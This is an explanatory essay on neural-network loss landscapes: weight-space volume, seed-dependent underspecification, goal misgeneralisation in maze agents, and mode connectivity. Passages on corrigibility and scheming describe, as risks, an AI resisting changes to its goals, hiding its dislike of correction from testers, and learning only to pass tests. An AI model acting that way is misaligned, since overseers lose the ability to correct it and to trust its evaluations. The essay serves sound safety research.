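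The plain version is correct on average, but in practice it nearly always underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is spread across all the axes. If r is the distance from the centre to the boundary in that direction, 1/r² is close to the average of 1/R² over the axis radii R, so almost every direction gives r ≈ 1.41. The true volume depends on the geometric mean of the radii, which is 10. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about (10/1.41)^n, where n is the number of weights. With a million weights, that is about 850,000 orders of magnitude. The missing volume lies in directions almost entirely along the long axes, and thousands of random samples won't include one.

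Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often and then correcting for that bias. In the example, the right amount of stretching would turn the ellipsoid into a ball, and a single direction would then give the ellipsoid's exact volume. For a real network, they estimate flatness from the squared slopes that Adam, a common training algorithm, already records. The method has at most a 1 in 10^m chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude, so the larger of two estimates is almost certainly the better one. Nobody knows how far the improved estimates still are below the true volume.

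A related measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how quickly a low-loss region shrinks as we tighten the limit on the loss. If V(c) is the volume around a solution in which the loss is at most c above its minimum, then for small c

V(c) is roughly proportional to c^λ,

and λ is the coefficient. A lower value means a flatter, less tightly determined solution. In the two-weight model the low-loss region is a strip along the line w1 + w2 = 1. Its width is proportional to the square root of c, so λ is ½. Once the extra example turns the loss into a bowl, the region shrinks in both directions and λ rises to 1. But before we add that example, λ is ½ everywhere on the line, so it can't distinguish the intended rule from "output x2".

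### The volume around a small language model

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a local volume of about 1 in 10^(3.6×10^8), using a cutoff of 0.01 nats. Spread over the weights, the exponent of 360 million comes to about 11.6 decimal digits per weight, or 39 bits.

The figure of 11.6 digits per weight overstates how precisely each weight must be set. That precision would take about 39 bits, and computers commonly store a weight in 16 or 32. Part of the improbability comes from the starting distribution, which puts most of its probability near its centre. If training moves a weight five standard deviations out, the probability density there is lower than at the centre by a factor of e^12.5. This adds more than five digits even if the network's behaviour barely depends on the weight's exact value. The estimator also tends to underestimate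 the probability, which inflates the number of digits further.

The figure is the chance of landing in this one neighbourhood without any training, not the probability that training produces Pythia 31M, and other neighbourhoods contain equally good language models. Developers routinely train models like this, so a tiny volume can't be much of an obstacle in itself. Volume also shrinks as a network learns. Scherlis and Belrose found that Pythia's volume dropped rapidly near the start of training, then fell smoothly for most of the rest. A network that has learned nothing can easily have the largest volume, so the volume hypothesis has to be a comparison among networks that fit the training data about equally well.

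### Networks deliberately trained to generalise badly

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, made such a comparison by training some networks to fail. They used the combined loss

(1 − β) × (loss on the training data) + β × (loss that rewards wrong answers on a second set of examples),

where β sets the strength of the second part. These "poisoned" networks fit the original training data but get new examples wrong.

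In one experiment, researchers trained a network to classify points arranged in a spiral. After every ten passes through the data, they started a poisoned search from the network's current weights, and each time they found a bad network nearby. These bad networks scored below 53% on new points, where guessing would score 50%, but the ordinary training run finished at 98.5%. In another experiment, on photographs of house numbers, a normal network and a poisoned one both fitted the training data perfectly, but the normal network scored 97.1% on new photographs and the poisoned one scored 28.2%.

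Huang and colleagues used the plain volume estimator and found that the regions around good house-number networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. They also trained a network to classify small photographs with 13 different training methods, two of which didn't use gradients. The network generalised far better with every method than a linear model with about as many weights as their main network. This suggests that much of the tendency to generalise comes from the networks rather than the training method.

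Later experiments also found smaller regions around poisoned networks. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found that adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was usually enough to make the resulting region noticeably smaller. Scherlis and Belrose found a smaller local volume for a poisoned image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They could detect the difference using only clean training images, on which the poisoned and normal networks behaved alike. They hope such measurements will eventually help to reveal backdoors or scheming.

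These results support the reply that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes to counting arguments, at least for overfitting. However, a poisoned network has to store wrong answers to many examples, which constrains many of its weights. An agent that has learned to run to the end of a CoinRun level needn't store any more than one that has learned to get the coin. The experiments show that networks that make elaborate mistakes occupy less volume, but not whether the same is true of networks that make simple ones.

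### Guessing from scratch

Volume does not seem to explain generalisation completely. If it did, a network found by drawing random weights until one fit the data should generalise as well as a trained network. Peleg and Hein (2024) tried this method, known as guess and check, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, and the guessed networks generalised worse than trained ones. The experiments used at most 32 examples. With two possible labels, a random function fits n examples with a probability of 1 in 2^n, which is about 1 in 4 billion for 32 examples.

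Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used techniques from molecular simulation to estimate the volume of weight space occupied by networks with a given loss and test score. In four machine-learning tasks, the low-loss networks that occupied the most volume generally did better on new data than networks trained in the usual way. The 2026 journal version reports a larger advantage for narrower networks.

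Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement, because Peleg and Hein had used very little and Yang and colleagues much more. They studied image classifiers with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Their method was a random walk through the possible networks that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The strength of the push needed to even out the visits shows how many networks have each combination. The results for one network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were:

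| Training images | Typical random network that fits them all | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The percentages are accuracy on new images. Across three network designs and two datasets, gradient descent's advantage was 21–30 points with 30 training images and 5–14 points with 600. The gap didn't narrow with every increase in training images, and it never closed. Volume apparently explains a good part of generalisation, and gradient descent seems to improve it further, at least in these small networks.

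Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the network's shape. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize* that, in a simple setting, the hypothesis fails when a network is wide enough compared with its depth and holds when it is deep enough compared with its width.

Fan and colleagues found a different limit. They compared a network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, which scored about 98% on new images, with one trained on just 60 of them, which scored about 68%. Both networks fit the 60 images, so both are solutions to the smaller problem. With only those images as training data, the worse network lies in the larger region, and training never finds the better one. Adding data shrinks both regions, but the worse network's shrinks much faster, until the better network's region is larger.

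If developers have too little informative data, training may miss a well-behaved network that fits everything they have collected, because the network occupies too small a region of weight space. They would then need more data that distinguish it from the other networks that fit.

Fan and colleagues used the plain estimator, so their absolute volumes are unreliable, though simpler measures of distance mostly gave the same ordering for MNIST. Larger regions don't always generalise better, even when the training data stay the same. In one of their experiments, a network learning arithmetic with remainders first memorised its examples and only much later began to solve new problems. Over that period its volume fell steadily, while its training loss hardly changed.

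### Guessing around pretrained weights

Guessing works far better if it starts from a pretrained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to the weights of language models and tested whether they became better at particular tasks. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = the probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m,

where θ stands for the pretrained weights, s for the score on a task, ε for the random change and m for the size of improvement required. Each weight's change came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001.

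In the Qwen2.5 family of language models, the density rose steadily as models grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On some tasks, most random changes to a model made it better. Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that makes thousands of random changes, keeps the 50 or so best models, and combines their answers by vote. For models of up to 8 billion weights, the method mostly matched or beat standard ways of improving them that used the same amount of training computation. When they applied it to models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size.

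Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that a change that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others. This specialisation increased with model size.

A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that variety in pretraining puts different specialists close together in weight space. They trained a network to continue several kinds of curve, such as waves and straight lines. Small changes to its weights then produced many different continuations, some of them much better for a particular test line. The same changes made hardly any difference to an untrained network, and a network trained only on straight lines had no room to improve.

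Some of the improvements are shallow. In a test of one model on 1,319 school maths problems, the changed versions fixed only the format of a correct answer on 19.0% of the problems and corrected a wrong answer on another 12.3%.

Solution density and local volume also measure different things. The Pythia figure is the chance of hitting one model's detailed behaviour from scratch, while solution density counts any sufficient improvement in one score. High density makes it more plausible that post-training can find good behaviour near the pretrained weights. But a test score might miss an unwanted change, and a neighbourhood with many different specialist models may well include badly behaved ones. Gan and Isola didn't measure how many of their improved models were aligned.

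### When the simpler rule is the wrong one

The main objection to the hopeful view is that volume favours simple functions, and the simplest function that fits the data may not be the one the developers want. In the two-weight model, for example, the most likely result was an average that the developers never asked for. For a real network, detecting signs of approval might likewise be simpler than working out whether it has helped someone.

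Belrose and Pope think a system only has to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet, and they apply this to a puzzle about frogs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, because both rules feed the frog equally well where most dots are flies. Belrose and Pope think selection doesn't need to settle this, which is fine for frogs in their usual pond. But the black-dot rule is arguably simpler, and it would fail if someone filled the pond with floating black pellets. People who worry about advanced AI mostly worry about similar cases, where a system meets an unfamiliar situation and a rule that used to work fails.

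Belrose and Pope also object that "simple" is ambiguous. If a simple goal is one with a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions, then "simple" just means "likely", and our sense of which goals sound simple wouldn't tell us what training will produce. They prefer to look at how networks learn, which they think counts against scheming. On their account, a deep network works like a collection of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that a scheme requires.

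A commenter on their essay replied that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous can already plan at length, so training must have overcome that difficulty. The reply is somewhat persuasive, although scheming would still take extra computation. The argument about long chains of reasoning also applies only to schemers. An agent that runs past a coin, or an assistant that seeks approval, can go wrong without elaborate reasoning.

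### Correcting a roughly aligned system

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the first system needn't be exactly right if it is corrigible, meaning that it helps people to notice and correct its mistakes and to stay in control. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values*, he says that an ordinary agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will tend to build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible agent would instead prefer its successors to have the overseer's actual preferences, because it knows that the overseer would want the distortion fixed. Christiano concludes that a neighbourhood of imperfect systems leads to the same good outcome, and describes it as a broad "basin of attraction".

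Christiano's basin describes how a system changes from one version to the next as developers test it, change its training or replace it. It has nothing directly to do with a basin of the loss. Successive versions might have different numbers of weights and so belong to different weight spaces. A network could be highly corrigible or resist correction whether its low-loss region is enormous or tiny. If the volume hypothesis holds, it might help explain how training reaches a roughly corrigible system, but Christiano's argument is about what happens afterwards.

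The argument depends on a system being corrigible, or willing to accept changes to its goals, before its other goals are right. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes. An AI with a slightly wrong goal may prefer to keep it. The paper describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible, which would be unnecessary if partly learned goals already were.

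Another critic accepts that developers could correct many flaws but expects the process to stall. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares this process to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They can fix every leak they see, but to prepare for the storm they need to understand how the ocean differs from the lake. The critic thinks AI developers have little comparable understanding of how training shapes behaviour in new conditions.

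Suppose a system has 100 flaws, tests can reveal 90 of them, and each round of correction removes half of the remaining visible ones. After ten rounds, fewer than one visible flaw remains on average, but all ten hidden flaws are still there, so further rounds barely help. Training against a visible flaw can make things worse if it only teaches the system to pass the test, because developers then lose their evidence of the problem.

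A defender could answer that a corrigible system would help look for the hidden flaws. The critic doubts that it would find many, since it would also be guessing how it will behave in conditions it has never faced. Making the changes gradually might help, but a capable system that came to dislike correction could hide that dislike from the people testing it.

The critic concludes that the approach is almost certain to fail. The critic reached this estimate by imagining flaws that tests would miss and judging how plausible they are, and admits that this method could exaggerate the risk. The objection is still serious for Christiano's argument, because a system that wants its developers to fix its flaws can only report the ones it knows about.

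## The view that the same training reaches different kinds of solution

The arguments about small targets and large regions both concern the kind of network that training usually finds. Some researchers doubt that there is a usual kind. They think repeating a training run with a new random seed can produce a network that scores just as well but behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs, so the network developers get depends partly on chance.

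In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Developers normally use held-out data, which are new examples from the same source as the training data, to check that a network has learned its task. If many networks pass this check equally well, incidental choices such as the random seed determine which one training produces.

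The two-weight model is underspecified in this sense. Its runs give different outputs on (1, 0), but they would all get a perfect score on new examples in which x1 equals x2. A developer who trained 100 of them and kept the one with the best test score would be choosing at random.

D'Amour and colleagues give a more practical example from epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate

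β − 1/D,

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days for which they are infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but neither number separately. Suppose infections grow by about 0.2 per day. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. In the standard model of an epidemic, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β·D. This comes to about 30% for one pair of values and under 5% for the other. Which pair a fitting program returns depends on the value of D it starts from.

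A network can fail on new inputs for reasons other than underspecification. Some networks that detect skin cancer rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks help on the training photographs because they reflect a doctor's judgement, so training pushes every run to use them. We would expect all the runs to fail in similar ways on photographs without ink. If the cause is underspecification, only some runs should fail. A developer can check which cause applies by retraining with new seeds.

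The better-behaved runs show that good behaviour needn't lower test performance, but the test score doesn't identify those runs. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude that developers can't use scores on familiar data to choose a network for unfamiliar data without further assumptions. They also trained several networks together with a penalty for relying on the same features. Three of these networks gave identical answers to most questions about a set of photographs while relying on different parts of the pictures. This proves that such solutions exist, but because the penalty encouraged these differences, it doesn't show that ordinary training would reach all of them.

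### The first experiments with repeated training

The best-known early experiment is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

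On held-out examples, the copies were nearly interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies picked the same label 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model might label it as implied if it has learned that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. Accuracy on these pairs averaged 19%, where guessing would give 50%, and ranged from 66.2% down to 0%, which means applying the wrong rule every time.

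All 100 copies shared one weakness, whatever their seed. None scored above 4% when the first sentence was in the passive voice, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", and the second had the student stopping the doctor.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss has many separate low points, all equally attractive to training. Test scores can't establish this, because the solutions of the two-weight model vary just as freely and all lie on one connected line. (Researchers later sorted these same BERT models into clusters by the barriers between them, which is more direct evidence.)

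A year later, D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a wide range of systems. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times with different seeds. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images. These all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives the average accuracy on several sets of photographs, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

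| Photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On some altered photographs, the runs differed ten or twenty times as much as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones. Networks that did well on one kind of alteration did not reliably do well on another, so no random seed was better in general.

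The medical results were mixed. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease performed similarly on images from camera types in the training data but varied more on images from a camera type absent from that data. The smaller number of test images from the absent type didn't easily explain the difference. Ten networks that classify skin conditions seemed to vary more on some skin types than overall. Of the four skin types that D'Amour and colleagues checked, only one showed more variation than chance would readily explain, with a p-value of 0.03. Four checks would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time by chance alone, so this is weak evidence.

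All of McCoy's copies shared one pretraining run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT from scratch 25 times to find out how much the results vary between pretraining runs. They then trained each model to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how strongly its choices correlated with the actual share of women in each of 60 occupations. A model with zero correlation doesn't use gender stereotypes about occupations, while one with a high correlation tends to link "she" with the nurse and "he" with the mechanic.

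Accuracy was fairly steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Sellam and colleagues repeated the pronoun training five times for each pretrained model to separate the effects of the two stages. Some of the variation came from the pronoun training, but the pretraining seed also contributed a lot. Two developers could follow the same recipe on the same text and get models that differ greatly in how much they stereotype, without being able to tell from the accuracy.

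### Maze agents with different goals

These experiments concern classifiers and simple language tasks. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examines the closest case to an AI that learns one goal or another. The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun had also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, the agents generally went to the gem, as if they had learned to look for a colour rather than a shape.

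Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in the original set-up. Shrinking the picture of the maze that the agents saw erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They drew new objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which also cut a training run from about 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes. This let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes (attempts at a maze).

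They measured ability and preference separately. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average to reach an object, while an agent moving at random needed 96. An agent's preference was the share of 1,000 new mazes in which it reached a given object before the other. Even an agent heading straight for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% counted as a full preference.

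The first 100 agents were trained on the yellow line. Each had a different seed, which set both its starting weights and its training mazes. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem, and most remained good at getting through the maze. Whether an agent seemed to follow shape or colour depended on its seed.

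This happens because an agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so a yellow line on a black background appears identically in the red and green grids, and an agent can find it using either. If the agent relies on the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the line from training, and the agent seems to have learned the shape. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see the green line, so it goes to the gem.

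This closely resembles the two-weight model, with the red grid as x1 and the green grid as x2. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds, then offered them a red line and a green line. Of the agents that had a preference, about half preferred red and half preferred green. Many others had no strong preference and had probably learned to use both grids, like the models near the middle of the line of solutions.

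The colour grids explain only part of the agents' preferences. An agent's choice between the red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Another 100 agents trained on a red line against black, which appears in just one grid and so should have removed the ambiguity. They still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek couldn't explain why.

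To look for rare results, they also trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in a single grid. A third had no colour preference and did well in every test.

The strong preference for the white gem wasn't a fluke of measurement, because each preference is based on 1,000 mazes, which keeps the sampling error below about 1.6 percentage points. Some oddities will still appear by chance among thousands of measurements, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain one agent's slightly circular preferences this way.

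If one run in 500 produces an agent like that, a study of ten seeds has about a 2% chance of including one. Studies of language models typically use ten seeds because each run is expensive. Such studies can show that most runs behave alike, but they can't rule out a rare run that produces an equally capable agent with a different goal. Nobody knows how often that happens outside toy mazes. Real images rarely contain pure colours, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn anything deeper than a colour.

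### How much of the variation is noise

Runs with different scores may not differ in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points on 10,000 test photographs. But when Jordan split the photographs into two halves, runs in the top quarter on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage on the first half was mostly luck.

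Suppose a network's mistakes on different photographs are independent of each other. The variance of the test score across runs is then

(1/n²) × the sum of ε(1 − ε) over all n photographs,

where ε is the share of runs that get a given photograph wrong. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Since variances add, real differences between the runs account for a standard deviation of roughly √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points.

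The result is a good reason to ignore small gaps between seeds on an ordinary test, but it can't explain the BERT experiment. Under the formula, noise can't produce a standard deviation above 50/√n points on a test of n questions. The BERT copies had a standard deviation of 17 points on the swapped sentences. Noise could produce that much only on a test of eight questions or fewer, and the real test was far longer.

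Jordan also found that the rule does not hold on unfamiliar data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, real accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. D'Amour and colleagues similarly found that their runs varied no more than random errors would suggest on ordinary photographs, but varied more than that on objects in unusual settings.

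Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe the largest of these repeated-training experiments on language models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They pretrained ten 7-billion-weight models on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They report that the standard deviation in benchmark scores across the ten models was generally well below the 95% confidence interval due to the limited number of test questions.

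The comparison makes the seeds look steadier than they were, because such an interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. The variation across seeds exceeded one standard error on five of the 14 tests. On Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.87 points, while the standard error was about 0.55. Independent mistakes couldn't produce that much variation, so the runs must have differed slightly in real ability. But these differences are about a point, far smaller than the gaps on the swapped sentences.

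Later stages of training may give less consistent results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one recipe for adapting a language model, with the same text and number of steps, and found that scores varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bar implies. The small Turkish language model's failures also differed between its three seeds, and this is unlikely to be chance. If the trials were independent and the seeds equally reliable, the probability of a difference that large would be less than 1 in 1,000.

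### Whether larger models come to agree

Two models with the same accuracy can disagree a lot, because they may get different questions right. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Scores at each size were similar except in two of the largest models. The loss jumped suddenly in those two runs, so a developer watching the training would have noticed something wrong, but there was no such warning with the maze agent that preferred white gems.

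To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, defined as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between runs, corrected for chance, settled at about 0.5. Two runs would then choose the same answer about 62% of the time on four-option questions where chance agreement is 25%. The runs disagree partly because these models are weak and often guess, which suggests that better models would agree more.

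Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed this agreement through training. They used five runs at each size from the same collection and measured the KL divergence between two runs' predictions of the next token. The runs went through four phases:

1. For about 16 steps, every run gives all tokens nearly equal probability, so the runs agree because they have learned nothing.
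2. Up to about step 256, the runs become much more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. Up to about step 2,000, they quickly grow apart as they start to use the surrounding text, each in its own way.
4. From then on, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest barely do, and finish about as far apart as they began.

The loss falls throughout, so during the third phase every run gets better at predicting text while becoming less like the others. The fourth phase is good evidence that scale reduces differences between runs. This is also to be expected, because models that predicted text perfectly would all assign the same probabilities to it.

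However, this reasoning covers only the kinds of text in the data. Someone who compared the two-weight models only on inputs where x1 equals x2 would conclude that they had converged completely. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Their runs agreed best on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they ended up further apart than they had been before training. Their largest models are also tiny by the standards of 2026, so convergence may have gone much further in today's systems.

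The evidence from image classifiers is mixed on whether larger networks vary less between training runs. Two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of photographs of objects in unusual settings, while two of the larger BiT networks disagreed on 6.4% and 25.3%. Yet the table shows that accuracy varied more between BiT runs than between ResNet-50 runs on the unusual settings and on photographs with altered contrast. All the BiT networks also shared one pretraining run, so the comparison leaves out any differences that separate pretraining runs would have added.

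### Whether more varied data narrows the differences

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training data with a wider range of sentence structures might make runs more consistent. Sellam and colleagues tested a similar remedy for gender stereotypes. They pretrained each of their 25 models for an additional 2.5% of the original number of steps, on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The correlation with real occupations had ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the models, and this range narrowed to 0.0 to 0.4. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and accuracy hardly changed.

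The swapped pronouns serve the same purpose as an example in which x1 and x2 differ. Swapping pronouns didn't remove the differences between runs, and neither average was zero. Repeating all of pretraining on swapped text lowered the average to 0.19, which wasn't clearly better than the short treatment.

The MultiBERTs models did respond differently to the test sentences, even if the score is a crude measure of gender bias in general. Every model was tested on the same 60 occupations, and differences between pretraining seeds persisted across repeated rounds of pronoun training. Sixty occupations is still a small set, and van der Wal and colleagues blame small and badly written tests for the large variation between seeds in their own bias results.

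Varied training data can help even when nobody has a particular distinction in mind. Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped, shifted and partly masked copies of each photograph. Jordan compared leaving out these alterations with discarding 80% of the photographs. Both reduced accuracy to about 87.5%, but leaving out the alterations produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs, and Jordan doesn't know why.

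Developers can use targeted data to settle only the distinctions they have thought of. Sellam and colleagues swapped pronouns because they suspected a problem with gender. Few people would have thought to add pure red and pure green lines to the maze before seeing that the agents responded to them differently. General variety in the training data may cover some of the remaining cases by accident, but developers have no easy way to tell which.

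Scale and variety are therefore most reassuring about abilities that are used constantly in training, such as grammar, common knowledge and ordinary problem-solving. They are much less reassuring about behaviour that training rarely or never exercises, such as what an agent does when it could escape its developers' control. Madaan and colleagues tested only abilities, so their results from ten models provide little evidence about such behaviour. Even refusals of harmful requests, which developers train for directly, can differ between training runs.

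Developers of the largest models usually can't afford to repeat pretraining many times, so they see only one of the possible results. If 5% of seeds produced a model with a dangerous goal, a developer with a single well-behaved model would have little chance of finding this out. D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating a stress test result as a fact about one trained network rather than about the training method. A developer who retrains a model the same way would then have to repeat the safety tests, even if the new model's ordinary scores match the old one's.

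## Whether separately trained networks are joined by paths of low loss

In the earlier example of a model that outputs a·b·x with target x, the solutions form two separate curves. The solutions satisfy a·b = 1, so neither weight can pass through zero to change sign.

Now suppose we add a second hidden unit (a neuron between the input and the output). The model outputs (a1·b1 + a2·b2)·x, and its solutions satisfy a1·b1 + a2·b2 = 1. If we write the weights in the order (a1, b1, a2, b2), the path

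(cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t), for t from 0 to π,

runs from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0). The loss is zero all the way, because cos²t + sin²t = 1. Halfway along, at (0, 0, 1, 1), the second unit does all the work, so the first unit's weights can pass through zero and change sign.

A change of variables shows that the solutions of the larger model form one connected set. Let u = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2, so that a·b = u² − v². With one unit, u² must equal 1 + v², so u is either the positive or the negative square root, and the solutions form two separate curves. With two units, u and v are points in a plane, and the squared length of u must equal 1 plus the squared length of v. For any v, u can be anywhere on a circle, so it can move continuously from one side to the other.

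The second unit helps because the task needs only one. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, studied purely linear networks whose hidden layers are exactly as wide as the input and output. With l layers of weights, the zero-loss solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces. Widening these networks doesn't change that number, because the input and output widen too and the task still needs every hidden unit. In the smallest three-layer case, adding a skip connection, which carries a signal past a layer, reduces the number of pieces from four to three.

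Proofs for nonlinear networks tend to require much spare capacity. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem by Nguyen that the low-loss set of one family of networks is connected if the first hidden layer has at least one more unit than there are training examples. For 50,000 photographs, that means at least 50,001 units. Experiments have found low-loss paths between much narrower networks.

### Measuring a barrier

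Let θA and θB be two solutions and L the loss. Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, define the barrier between them as

B(θA, θB) = the maximum, for t from 0 to 1, of L((1 − t)·θA + t·θB) − [(1 − t)·L(θA) + t·L(θB)].

The first term is the loss at a point on the straight line, and the bracket is the loss that point would have if the loss changed evenly from one end to the other. Some researchers instead subtract the plain average of the two end losses, as in *BUMP* (2026). The two versions agree when the ends have equal loss.

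Two networks can behave identically even when the barrier between them is high. In the one-unit model, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) lie on the same curve and compute the same function. At their midpoint, (5.05, 5.05), the model outputs about 25.5x, so the squared error at x = 1 is about 600. The barrier grows without limit as the pairs become more lopsided.

### Curved paths, then straight ones

In 2018, two groups, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, found that a simple curve of low loss joins almost any two trained networks. Draxler's group started with the straight line between two networks and repeatedly bent it to lower the loss along it. Another method uses a chain of straight segments and trains the corners' positions. In the two-unit model, the straight line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0) reaches a squared error of 1 at x = 1. Adding a corner at (0, 0, 1, 1) lowers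 the highest error to 0.25, and more corners would bring the chain closer to the zero-loss curve.

Straight low-loss paths are rarer. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), they usually require that the two networks share the early part of their training or that their weights be matched up first. The matching approach comes from Rahim Entezari and colleagues, who conjectured in 2021 that straight low-loss paths join nearly all the solutions gradient descent finds in wide enough networks, once the hidden units of one network are reordered to match the other's.

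Reordering units along with their weights doesn't change the output, because the next layer adds up the signals it receives, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. In symbols,

W2·φ(W1·x) = (W2·Pᵀ)·φ(P·W1·x),

where W1 and W2 hold the incoming and outgoing weights, P is the reordering, Pᵀ undoes it, and φ is a function that the layer applies to each unit separately. A layer of 512 units has more than 10^1,166 possible orders, so two runs that learned the same thing would almost never store it in the same order.

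Nobody can try them all. A common shortcut is weight matching, a method from Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues that Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. It needs no training data:

1. Take a layer, and score every pairing of a unit in network A with a unit in network B. The score is the sum of the products of their corresponding incoming weights, plus the same sum for their outgoing weights.
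2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total score, and reorder B's units accordingly.
3. Do the same for the other layers, and keep cycling through them until nothing changes, because the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours.

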